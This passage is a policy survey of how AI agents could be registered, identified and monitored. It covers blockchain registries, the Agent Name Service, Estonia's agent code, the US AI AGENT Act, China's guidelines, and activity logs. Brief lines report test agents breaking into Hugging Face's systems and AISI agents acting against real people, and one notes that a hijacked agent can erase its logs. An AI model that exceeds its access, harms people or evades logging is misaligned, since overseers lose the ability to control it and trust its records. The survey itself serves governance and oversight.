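In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a three-tier register that owners would want to join. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system. Standard registration turns the agent into a "legal-governance object", a new legal category with defined attributes, and gives the owner legal protections in return. Full registration also requires a surety bond, a third party's guarantee to pay if the owner doesn't. The owner would post the bond through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed steps automatically. To resolve disputes, the owner would also adopt a Ricardian contract, an agreement that both people and software can read.

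The main reward is limited liability, though courts could lift the cap on an owner's losses in cases of abuse, as with an A-corp. Suppose the law limited Acme's liability to a bond of €50,000, and its agent wrongly cancelled orders, costing customers €80,000. The customers would be €30,000 short, whereas without the cap they could have sued Acme for the full amount, provided they could find it and prove their case. The public therefore gives up part of its claims for a better chance of recovering the rest. This is worthwhile when the owner would otherwise have been untraceable, but not when the owner is an established company that customers could have sued anyway.

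Werbach expects the register to supply the information that insurers need, and the resulting insurance market to sustain the system without government mandates. But a government would still have to create the reward, a liability shield, because a private register can't take away a stranger's right to sue. A proposal for Delaware, described in Fortune (2026), would offer a shield on a small scale, only inside a supervised trial and only to participants that follow its rules. Participants would have to hold capital in proportion to their liability, and consumer-protection and criminal law would still apply in full.

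Limited liability also appeals least to the owners whom victims most need to find. An owner who has no assets or hides well has little to fear from a lawsuit, and so gains little from a cap on damages. Werbach's design would probably attract cautious businesses first.

### The Agent Name Service

The domain name system (DNS) turns a website's name into a network address, but it doesn't check who is behind the name. The Agent Name Service (ANS) would add that check for agents. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) set out the original design, in which each agent's name included its protocol, function, provider and version. Two companies could have claimed the same name, so Huang and colleagues suggested that a body like ICANN might have to settle disputes. The 2026 redesign avoids part of this problem by building each name from a domain that the company already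 controls.

Registration of Acme's agent would work as follows:

1. Acme sends its domain, the agent's version and network addresses, and a request for a certificate to a registration authority, the organisation that checks applications.
2. The authority tests whether Acme controls the domain by asking it to publish a particular code there.
3. Acme receives an identity certificate for this version of the agent. It also needs a server certificate for the domain, of the kind that secure websites use, and can supply one it already has.
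4. The authority adds a signed entry to a transparency log, a record that grows but whose structure exposes any later alteration or deletion.
5. The authority sends Acme the text of several DNS records, and Acme publishes them.

To ask about an order, a shopper's agent would start with Acme's DNS records. It would look for entries that match its own protocol, choose the newest version, and follow the link to a description of the agent. Before sending anything, it could check the server certificate, compare it with a fingerprint in DNS, and get proof of registration from the log. Courtney and colleagues call these levels of checking bronze, silver and gold. The shopper's agent chooses the level, so two visitors to the same agent may have very different grounds for trusting it. To find a company whose domain it doesn't have, the shopper's agent would need a separate directory, which anyone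 could build from the log.

Acme must register a new version whenever it changes the agent's code or configuration. The design sets a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for each authority. A million agents that each changed once a week would produce nearly 6,000 an hour, so a large network would need several authorities or much faster ones.

When Acme retires the agent, it asks the authority to revoke the registration, which is irreversible. The authority logs the revocation and gives Acme a list of DNS records to delete. Other agents should be able to see within five minutes that the identity certificate is invalid. The authority must also revoke a registration if it finds that the domain has passed to someone else. For suspicious changes, it can use a milder, reversible measure called "suppression". If a hacker redirects Acme's record to a malicious address, for example, independent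 monitors can report the mismatch. Once enough monitors agree and the authority confirms the mismatch, it logs a suppression, and directories that follow the log drop the agent.

All this establishes identity, and Courtney and colleagues say that the authority doesn't judge whether an agent behaves well. The minimum identity check is also weak. In their example, a payment agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier, and an attacker has set up a convincing fake under a similar domain name. The attacker controls that domain, so it could register an agent there. To tell the two apart, the payment agent would need a verified company identity, which is optional. They also worry that a supplier could pass an audit and then quietly change its model, because the log shows only the version the supplier declared. They leave proof of the running code for future work.

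The 2026 draft expired on 15 October without becoming an internet standard. GoDaddy, a domain company that employs one of the draft's contributors, has described a proof of concept with its own registration authority in *Building Trust at Internet Scale*. It has also promised the project to the Linux Foundation, according to *GoDaddy Pledges to Submit ANS Service to Linux Foundation*. Singapore is exploring whether to adapt the domain name system to track agents, according to a November 2026 news report cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*.

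### Registers on a blockchain

*ERC-8004* is a standard for programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and on compatible networks. It lets anyone who pays a small fee register an agent without a registration authority. Each entry contains a number, an owner and a link to a file, usually stored elsewhere, that describes the agent. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) explains that the entry is a token of the kind people use to trade digital art, so the owner can sell it. A buyer of Acme's token would get Acme's identifier and the old reviews attached to it.

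The blockchain proves who controls the token and which file it points to, but not that the owner is connected to Acme, so a stranger could also register an "Acme Support Agent". The standard includes a reputation registry for reviews and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work. According to its text, the standard can't guarantee that an agent's advertised functions work or are harmless.

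A companion proposal, Ethereum's *Minimal Agent Registry* (ERC-8122), lets anyone set up a separate register, for example for agents that test computer security. It keeps each agent's details on the blockchain so that outsiders can't remove or alter them. The proposal's security section contains only the word "None", although outsiders can't remove or correct false descriptions and nothing stops an impostor from opening an official-looking register.

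ERC-8004 has attracted many registrations but far fewer working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on three networks up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service, about 12,000 agents in total. On Ethereum, 53% had no file at all, and 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of the entries. Bulk registration can be innocent, since some platforms register agents and then pass the tokens to customers, but the number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents exist. The same caution applies to the 386,665 identities that *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted across 26 networks on 3 August.

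The reviews are even less reliable. A simple average lets one reviewer move an agent's score to almost any value. If an agent has *n* scores with an average of *m*, a single new score of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* changes the average to *t*. Say Acme's agent has 99 scores that average 90. A rival can bring the average down to zero with a single score of −8,910, which the register accepts. A version of the standard's text limits scores to between 0 and 100 and requires the agent's permission for each reviewer, but the programs that Xiong and colleagues studied enforced neither rule. The median cost of a manipulation was under six cents on every network.

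Fake reviewers are common. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated groups. When they removed those reviewers' reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid reviews left. Ethereum's standard tells users to choose which reviewers to count, but the services meant to tell them which reviewers to trust don't exist yet. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying each identity to physical hardware, which should make it more expensive to create thousands of fake accounts.

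### ETHOS, a global register with risk tiers

A year before ERC-8004 went live, *On the ETHOS of AI Agents* (Chaffer, Goldston and colleagues, 2024) proposed a worldwide blockchain register with far more supervision. ETHOS would sort agents into four risk tiers and ban those with unacceptable risk, such as agents used for mass surveillance. High-risk agents, such as those used in medical diagnosis, would face strict audits and continuous monitoring. A customer-service agent like Acme's would be a moderate risk, so Acme would have to tell users that they were dealing with an AI agent, protect their privacy, check the agent for bias and insure it. Personal assistants and other minimal-risk agents would need only self-certification and basic compliance.

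Acme's record would also list the agent's intended use, the countries where it works, its performance and its audit results. Data services called oracles would send reports about the agent's conduct to the blockchain. Validators would check these reports and lose a deposit if they approved false ones. Programs could then automatically move the agent to a higher tier or revoke its compliance certificates. Developers, regulators, auditors, ethicists and users would vote on the rules and on whether to approve high-risk agents, and the votes of relevant experts would count for more.

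ETHOS, unlike ERC-8004, would let a group of voters correct the register, but somebody would have to decide who counts as an expert. A person with many accounts might also gain many votes, just as fake reviewers now distort scores. Chaffer and colleagues suggest that programs could penalize an agent automatically by freezing its deployment, but an agent on Acme's own server keeps running unless Acme or its hosting company obeys. The owner of a surveillance agent that ETHOS would ban also has no reason to register it.

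ETHOS was a concept, and its main parts have since appeared in separate projects. ERC-8004 provides blockchain identities and reviews for agents, but no risk tiers, votes or insurance. Its validation registry comes closest to the supervision proposed in ETHOS, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the three networks. Like ETHOS, Werbach's plan combines tiers, a blockchain and insurance, but it uses legal protection to attract owners.

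### Tying an entry to legal authority

*Law at the Speed of AI*, from November 2026, proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which, unlike the designs above, would check each of an agent's actions against the authority its owner gave it. Its register would record every agent as a legal object linked to an identified person or company. A "Genesis Contract" would establish who owns the agent, and an "Agent Workforce Mandate" would set out what the agent may do, when it must ask a human, and how its owner can retire it.

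Suppose the mandate allows Acme's agent to refund up to €100. When a customer's agent asks for €400, a program called a legal interlock compares the refund with the mandate before any money moves, and sends the request to a responsible person. If another company's agent asks for data that the contract between the two companies doesn't allow it to access, the interlock refuses. Rules with numbers are easy to check, but for a duty to act "reasonably", the parties would name a human or an AI model to judge, or leave the question to a court afterwards.

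The public part of the register would not show Acme's name. A business partner would learn it from the credentials the agent presents, and the mandate would stay in a private system. This protects trade secrets, but a stranger harmed by the agent might need the registrar's help to find out whose it was.

Any helper or copy that the agent creates would need its own entry before acting and could have no more authority than its creator. Revoking the first agent's authority would also end theirs. The system is weakest against copies made outside it, for example from an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) on private hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* relies on registered participants to refuse such copies, so the protection depends on how many businesses take part. Simulations have not yet established whether this would control copying or what it would cost.

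### Which design serves which purpose

| Design | Finding an agent | Proving its identity | Making someone accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents, Inc* | Secondary | Unique identifier | Main purpose, through legal status, bonds and insurance |
| Agent Name Service | DNS records and separate directories | Main purpose, for a domain and a declared version | Only with a verified company identity, which is optional |
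| ERC-8004 and ERC-8122 | Main strength, through a public list | Control of a token, not a link to a company | Only if the owner volunteers a name |
| ETHOS | A single global list | Credentials with audit results | Developer details, insurance and revocable certificates, on paper |
| AULA | Secondary | Credentials tied to the entry | Main purpose, through an identified legal person |

*Solo-Agent-Earn Registration* (2026), a draft hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, shows most clearly how identity differs from accountability. It would let agents with no human or organisation behind them register by paying. Such an agent could prove that it was the same agent over time, but anyone it harmed would still have nobody to sue.

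### Who corrects a false entry across borders?

Supporters argue that decentralised registers suit agents that work across borders. An agent in Kenya and one in Brazil can read the same entry without relying on a registrar in either country, and no single operator can exclude a rival or shut the list down. Chaffer and colleagues add that a central authority might serve the interests it is meant to control. These are real advantages for finding agents and preserving their history, but they matter less when an entry is false.

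Suppose someone abroad uses ERC-8004 to register a fake "Acme Support Agent" that collects customers' card numbers. Acme can't edit or delete the entry. It can post a bad review, attach replies to the fake's good reviews and ask the websites that display the register to hide it. The impostor can buy more good reviews for a few cents each. Acme could also go to court, but a judge who ordered a correction would need to reach the entry's unknown owner, because only the owner can change it.

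ANS gives Acme an authority to complain to. The impostor would have to take control of Acme's domain to register under it, and trademark owners already have an arbitration procedure for look-alike domains. Courtney and colleagues have not yet worked out how ANS itself would settle disputes. An authority abroad might ignore Acme's complaint, but Acme would at least know which authority to contact, and that authority would have the power to act.

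Removing a harmful agent's entry won't stop it under any of these designs. The agent runs on somebody's computer, and revoking its credential only helps if shops, banks and other agents check for a valid one and refuse to deal with agents that lack it. An agent that steals passwords from careless users may never need a credential.

A register can keep a permanent history and still correct its entries. The ANS log keeps every past event as evidence for investigators, but lets an authority mark an agent as suppressed or revoked to warn customers. The most promising arrangement for cross-border agents is therefore probably a federation of several registers that share a format, each run by an organisation that a court can reach. ANS allows for several authorities, and AULA would give each country a "home registry" for agents whose owners are based there. However, an owner could set up a company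 wherever the checks are laxest, and the other registers would then have to decide whether to trust entries from that register.

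## Government registers in Estonia, the United States and China

A court can order a registrar in its own country to correct a false entry, which gives government registers an advantage over public blockchains. In 2026, governments or lawmakers in three countries published plans to register agents or the parties behind them. Estonia would give people a code for the agent that acts for them. An American bill would register companies that offer agents to consumers. China's government wants to explore platforms that list agents along with their developers and abilities. None of these plans has yet become a law that requires anyone to register an agent.

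| | Estonia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the register would hold | A code that links a person to an agent | Providers of agents that act for users on large platforms | Agents, with their digital identities, declared abilities, developers, deployment methods, protocols and certificates |
| Who must register | Nobody; individuals may register one agent each at first | Any provider whose agents use a platform's special interface, including people who run their own agent | Undecided |
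| Who checks | The state links the code to a person; critics say the agent also needs strong authentication | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a certification body that it recognises | Undecided for the platform; regulators would oversee filing and testing in sensitive sectors |
| What happens without registration | No announced penalty; a service may mistake the agent for its user | Platforms may refuse the agent | No stated consequence for staying off the platform; regulators could restrict uses in sensitive sectors |
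| Legal status | Bill with cabinet approval since 12 November 2026; parliament must pass it | Bill S. 5051, before a Senate committee | Policy guidelines of 8 May 2026 |

### Estonia's agent code

Estonians use a state-backed electronic identity to log in to public services and sign documents. To get an AI agent's help with one errand, a person may have to give it access to everything they can reach themselves. In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for "AI ID codes" to solve this problem. According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), an agent would act for a person, company or organisation with limited powers that others could verify. For example, a user could let the agent view data without changing it, prepare a document, or make payments up to a set amount.

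The bill that followed is narrower. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which relays a report by the public broadcaster ERR, describes a code in a shared register that would let authorities check whom an agent is acting for. The initial plan allowed people and companies to register several agents. By late October, the government had decided to let only individuals register at first, with one agent each, and to assess how the system worked before going further.

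Under these limits, a hospital's purchasing agent couldn't have a code, and someone who uses one agent for travel and another for banking would have to choose between them. The one-agent limit also requires the state to decide what counts as one agent. If the code stands for the user's authority, it could cover several instances and remain valid after a change of model, but it wouldn't show which instance had acted.

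Liina Vahtras, the minister for the economy and industry, justifies the plan by citing risks in everyday uses of agents, which she sees as a reason for state regulation. People let agents analyse their emails, review their bank balances and buy flights, and sometimes give them credit card details. Registration would help a service or an investigator find out whose agent made a purchase, but a registered agent could still leak a card number.

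### Cybernetica's objections

Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments on the draft. It called the proposal incomplete and contradictory, warned that it could be dangerous in its current form, and advised ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper, the company's development manager, told ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. He said the agent would also have to authenticate itself and sign documents as securely as Estonians now do with an ID card or the phone-based services Mobile-ID and Smart-ID.

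Authentication means proving that whoever presents an identity is entitled to use it. An Estonian ID card does this with a secret key on its chip, which the holder unlocks with a PIN. A code without a key is more like a customer number, which anyone who has seen it can repeat. Suppose Mari registers an agent, and a thief's program presents the agent's code to the tax office. The tax office finds Mari's name in the register, which makes the impostor more convincing. If no other program could produce her agent's signature, Mari could later show that a false tax return came from another program, and the tax office could show if it came from hers.

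Ansper also warned that agents could weaken the protection people already have. If Mari's agent had broad authority but weaker security than her ID card, a criminal could attack the agent instead of the card. Estonia's system is now hard to break into, and such an agent would make it easier.

Vahtras said that the codes would not give agents their own identities, and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This clarifies that an agent would not become a new kind of person, although Michal had spoken in June of "official digital identities for AI agents". Vahtras's explanation doesn't answer Ansper's point about security, because a service can reliably distinguish Mari from her agent only if it has proof of which of them is connected.

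Other government bodies had only 12 days to respond to the draft, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in a Russian-language Estonian business newspaper. Practitioners, state agencies and lawyers had criticised the draft by 19 October. The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve it by the deadline, and no ministry did.

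On 12 November, Estonia's cabinet approved a bill to create a code for AI agents, despite criticism. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reports that the code is meant to show whether a person or their agent performed an action, and to ensure that the agent's actions are safe, controllable and linked to a particular person. Supporters called the plan a bold step, while critics called it a publicity stunt. The bill would amend the Public Information Act, according to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026). The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, still has to pass it before it becomes law.

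### How Estonian services would check an agent's authority

The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a separate €1 million project, running from May 2026 to April 2028, to work out how public services can verify whom an agent represents and what it may do. The project addresses part of what the agent code leaves out, focusing mainly on how an institution checks an agent's authority rather than on how a user grants it, which the agent-code plan covers.

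The project treats retrieving information, performing an action and obtaining a person's approval or signature separately. If Mari lets her agent look up the rules and records for a building permit, the agent still needs permission to submit an application, and Mari may still have to sign it herself. The project's principles also require that users can withdraw permissions and that services then block any further action under them.

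The authority plans to test one complete public service, including permission checks and evidence of what the agents did. It will also assess whether existing Estonian systems are good enough. One of these, Pääsuke, already manages the right to represent someone else in connected services. People could receive agent codes well before public services have a tested way to check what the agents are allowed to do, which could cause trouble.

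### The AI AGENT Act

The American proposal is meant to promote competition between companies. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, wants consumers to be able to use their own AI agents on large platforms. An Amazon customer, for example, could use an independent shopping agent instead of Amazon's Alexa. The platform would have to admit the agent, and in return the agent's provider would have to register with the FTC, the federal agency for consumer protection and competition.

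The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June and invited comments. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051 (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine identifies four parts in the introduced bill: users' right to delegate to an agent, platforms' duty to let registered agents work, the duties that agents owe their users, and the FTC's registration system. The June draft has the same four parts, is also 25 pages long and refers to the same federal laws, so it is probably a close guide to the bill's details, although individual provisions may have changed.

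*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the register as one for "trusted AI agents". But the June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), requires providers to register, and defines a provider as anyone who operates or offers such an agent. One registration could therefore cover a product with millions of instances. The definition also includes people who run an agent only for themselves, so someone who set up OpenClaw at home to use a platform's interface would have to register with the same federal agency as a large AI company.

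Under the draft, an agent would gain access in four steps:

1. The provider registers before any of its agents uses a platform's interface. The FTC may let it register through self-attestation, which means the provider's own statement that it meets the terms.
2. The FTC or a certification body evaluates the registration within 180 days.
3. A user authorises the agent, and the platform verifies that the request comes from that user.
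4. If the user withdraws the authority, the platform receives prompt notice and may shut the agent out.

The draft doesn't make clear whether an agent can start work during the evaluation. If it can, the register could list a provider for nearly six months based only on the provider's own statements.

### Certification and removal

The FTC could recognise independent bodies to certify providers. These bodies would publish standards at least as strict as the bill's duties and reassess providers periodically. Certification would create a "rebuttable presumption" of compliance, so the FTC would assume that a certified provider had followed the rules unless evidence showed otherwise. The FTC couldn't recognise a body if a single provider or platform owned it, controlled it or supplied most of its revenue. These limits should prevent the worst conflicts of interest, but a body that earned a tenth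 of its income from each of ten providers would still depend on the companies it certified.

The FTC could deregister a provider that violated its duties, or whose agent did. Since the register lists providers, removing one would cut off all of its agents, including those that had caused no trouble. The FTC might reasonably hesitate to deregister a company with millions of users over one faulty product.

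Fines are a less drastic option. The FTC could punish a violation as it punishes unfair or deceptive business practices, and would count each affected user as a separate violation. It could also act against platforms that break the rules. Users, platforms and agents could all file complaints.

### What agents and platforms would owe

The draft's duties towards users resemble those of a lawyer or trustee. An agent would have to:

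- protect the user's data, and not use it for advertising, profiling or sale;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense or causing foreseeable harm;
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
- act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request.

A provider could not remove these duties through its terms of service, even with the user's consent. It would also have to take reasonable measures to make sure its agents comply. Software can't pay a fine, so a duty on an agent can be enforced only if a person or company is held responsible for breaches.

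A separate duty would bar an agent from transferring a user's authority to another company or its agent without the user's express and specific permission, which the user could later withdraw. The recipient would owe the user the same duties as the first agent. If these rules had covered Nadia's flight, her assistant would have needed her permission before it authorized the booking agent to buy the ticket, and she might have noticed then that the word "refundable" was missing. But frequent requests could also lead users to approve by reflex, as tired reviewers do. The wording seems to exclude helpers run by the same provider, so an agent could divide a task among many copies of itself without asking the user.

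The duties on platforms apply to consumer services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These include social media, shops, personal finance and AI services. A platform would have to give agents access on fair terms and offer competitors an interface that works as well as the one for its own agent. It could limit heavy use or charge for it, but only in proportion to its costs and risks.

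A platform could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered, if the agent repeatedly helped fraud or malicious activity, or if the user had withdrawn consent. It could also refuse an agent that failed the platform's privacy and security standards, but it would have to file those standards with the FTC and report the reasons for each refusal. The provider would then have 14 days, a provisional figure, to fix the problem, and could appeal to the FTC. These rules would make platforms responsible for much of the daily enforcement while limiting their power to use security as an excuse to keep out competitors.

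Some of the technical standards the system depends on don't exist yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days after the bill became law to find or develop protocols for verifying agents, checking their registration and withdrawing permission in real time. Platforms would have to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, two months before NIST's deadline.

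### Criticism of the American bill

Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, questions whether anyone can yet enforce the duties in the draft. Checking whether an agent was loyal may require a reliable record of why it acted, which current systems can't provide. When several agents interact, it may also be impossible to trace a bad result to the agent responsible. The draft requires only records of actions, which are easier to keep than records of reasons. Records of actions would show that an agent bought a €90 kettle when a similar one cost €60, but not whether it was favouring a business partner.

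Goodman adds that the agent may not know what loyalty requires. The user might have wanted the cheapest kettle, the most durable one or one from a company with good labour practices. If the agent guesses wrong, an honest mistake may look the same as self-dealing. The certification bodies would need a way to tell the two apart before their approval meant much. Goodman doesn't think the missing technology is an insurmountable problem, since Congress could fund and require the development of auditing methods.

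Goodman argues that the registration rules may assume a more independent FTC than now exists. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Providers must be registered to use the interfaces, so political pressure on the FTC could affect which companies reach consumers. The right to appeal to the FTC would offer them little protection from that pressure.

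The bill also covers only part of what consumer agents do. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and visit websites as the user. Such an agent doesn't use the special interface, so its provider might avoid registration. The bill doesn't settle when an agent's agreement legally binds its user or who pays for an unauthorised purchase. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive room than expected, the register would identify the agent's provider, but that wouldn't determine who should pay.

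Warner cited a recent incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The register would probably have done little to prevent it, because those agents were not shopping for a consumer and had not requested access through an approved interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the incident still supports the bill's provisions on security and on shutting out malicious agents.

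Warner was the only sponsor when the bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending there. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Congress never passed Warner's ACCESS Act of 2019, which would have opened large social media platforms to competing services in a similar way.

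### China's Implementation Opinions

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on agents: the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planner) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Opinions cover far more than shopping, and they promote agents as well as regulating them. The Cyberspace Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) links the Opinions to a national target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar AI applications by 2027.

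The official English summary of the Opinions, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls them "guidelines" and gives no date on which they become enforceable. Some commentators give the date as 15 July 2026, probably because separate Chinese rules on human-like AI started that day. The provisions on agents mostly set tasks for officials and industry, such as studying an idea or improving a standard. They are important as a guide to future Chinese rules, but they do not yet contain a general duty for companies to register, with a deadline for doing so.

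China's plan to register AI agents is at an early stage. Authorities are to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The platforms would manage agents' digital identities, help people and other agents find them, and list what they can do. They would also hold information on developers, deployment methods, interface protocols and compliance certificates.

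Such a platform would combine a directory with an identity system. A factory looking for a delivery agent could search by ability, check that its own systems support the agent's protocol, and see whether the agent has a certificate. A regulator could use the same entry to contact the developer about a fault. But the listed information doesn't include the agent's principal, so a regulator who wanted to know whose goods the agent was delivering might have to ask the company that ran it.

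The Opinions don't specify whether there would be one platform or several, who would run them, or whether an unregistered agent could still deal with registered ones. They present the platforms as part of a larger plan for an "intelligent internet", in which agents could recognise, pay and work with one another. Registration could then become necessary even if no law required it, because other agents might refuse to deal with unregistered ones.

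### Three classes of decision

The Opinions also call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make by itself. They don't specify which decisions belong in each class. For example, a household agent might be allowed to compare prices by itself, but need authorisation to pay and leave decisions about medical treatment to the user. Geopolitechs lists questions that companies would then face when designing products, such as whether an agent can delete files, email customers, submit government forms or approve loans.

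Users are to keep the right to know what an agent does on its own and the final say over its decisions. This is easy to arrange when an agent suggests a purchase and waits for approval, but harder when it has already sent the money, because overruling the agent achieves little if nobody can reverse the payment. Future rules could limit autonomous decisions to those that a user can undo, or set low spending limits.

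The Chinese classes and Estonia's Reason Reserve project address a similar problem. Estonia's project starts from what a public service should allow an agent to see, do or sign, while the Chinese classes start from how much choice the user keeps. A payment could fail the Estonian test if the service has no valid permission for it, or the Chinese test if the user has authorised a payment that the rules reserve for a person.

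### Filing, testing and recall

The Opinions would regulate agents more strictly where mistakes could do more damage. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the Cyberspace Administration and the relevant regulators would decide where companies may use agents. They could require companies to file information about an agent, have it tested, and recall it if it proves faulty. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions would rely on companies' own assessments, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

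Geopolitechs expects these stricter requirements to affect uses such as medical diagnosis, financial risk control, judicial work and public security. If a hospital's diagnostic agent began to miss signs of a disease, a recall could require the provider to withdraw or repair the version in use. Filing only the product's name wouldn't be enough, because each hospital would have to know which version it was running. If customers had changed the agent's instructions or tools, testing the original product might not reveal the fault.

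Regulators could introduce these sector rules through industry laws and standards, so the rules could bind companies before any national registration platform exists. The Opinions support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. They also encourage third-party testing and voluntary credit ratings for companies, which could lead to penalties for hiding defects or abusing the technology. An agent for office work, which is outside these sectors, might face little official scrutiny, although misconduct could still damage its provider's reputation.

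Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts find warnings of catastrophe overstated because they think people can restrain agents with computing quotas, credit limits, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. These controls work best when one operator holds them all, so they are less reassuring when agents from several companies interact.

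### One faulty order under three registers

These registers would work differently in response to the same mistake. Suppose a shopping agent orders 300 pairs of headphones from a large online marketplace when its user wanted three.

Estonia's register could help the marketplace recognise that an agent had placed the order and identify the person it acted for. The marketplace would still need other evidence to learn who built the agent or whether the user had typed the wrong number.

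The American register would identify the provider, and the user could ask for the agent's record of its actions. If that record showed that the user had asked for three pairs, the FTC might have grounds to act against the provider. The user and the marketplace would still have to settle who paid for the other 297 pairs.

Investigators could use a Chinese platform of the kind the Opinions describe to find the developer and check whether the agent had a certificate. This would be most useful if the same fault had affected many customers. The absence of a named principal would matter less here than for an agent with no account, because the marketplace would probably know its own customer.

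A register that recorded each agent's principal, provider and version would answer more of these questions than any of the three plans, but it would also collect more personal data and require more frequent updates. It would still miss agents that log in with their users' passwords. The marketplace could distinguish such an agent from an ordinary customer only by its behaviour.

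## Logs and real-time monitoring

A register can show whose agent ordered 300 pairs of headphones, but not why it ordered so many. To find that out, or to stop the order in time, somebody has to observe what the agent does. An activity log records what an agent received and did, for later inspection. Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, so that a person or an automated system can intervene. Both can cover unregistered agents, as long as somebody can observe them.

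### Visibility into AI agents

Much of the current vocabulary comes from Chan, Ezell and colleagues' *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They define visibility as information about where, why and how people use agents, and who those people are. They suggest three ways to get this information, namely identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They present these as options to study and do not call for governments to impose them straight away.

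Monitoring doesn't require storage. A messaging service can delete an abusive message as soon as a filter catches it, without keeping anybody's chats. Some cloud companies were already selling access to language models with checks for abuse but no lasting logs. Google's service kept logs for 72 hours.

A real-time monitor has to act immediately, so it works best with clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on sending out card numbers. It could also pause an agent that starts an unusual number of helper agents until the user confirms, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Logs are better for harm that appears slowly. A recruiting agent might give a plausible reason for each rejection and still turn down one group far more often over a year. To detect this pattern, a company may have to keep logs after the agent has stopped running and link them to the logs of any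 agent that took over its work.

Logs can be more or less intrusive. A company could store only summaries or samples of what an agent did, record every action above some threshold, or keep everything. Chan and colleagues want the level of detail to rise with the risk, so an agent that trades shares would face rules at least as strict as those for human traders.

What a company can record depends on its role. The deployer can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, although it may choose not to keep them. An airline sees only the requests that reach its booking system. A cloud host can see how much computing a customer uses, but not necessarily what for.

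### Agents without a large provider

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no deployer to keep a log. Chan and colleagues would rely on gatekeepers, which are businesses that agents must go through and that can refuse them. A cloud host could ask customers with very large deployments to prove that they keep logs, and a bank could turn away agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer. A small agent on a home computer avoids the cloud host's check, and it may also avoid the bank's if it uses the bank's website as a person would.

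These checks also create dangers. A few companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If useful services refused agents from outside an approved group, people would have to use approved agents, even if those agents met their needs poorly or mishandled their data.

A milder approach would give people free logging software and a reason to use it. For example, courts could count good records in a user's favour when deciding liability. This might work for careful hobbyists, but Chan concedes in his own summary of *Visibility into AI Agents* that self-monitoring doesn't prevent deliberate misuse.

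### What has changed since 2024

Logging and real-time monitoring of agents now have wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, began monitoring its own tests in real time after some of its agents acted against real people (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format, partly to meet the logging rules in the EU AI Act.

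*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep their logs in a simple file that a malicious add-on can overwrite, so an attacker who takes over an agent may also be able to erase the evidence. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the American standards institute, has called for logs that agents themselves can't tamper with.

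### What a useful log entry contains

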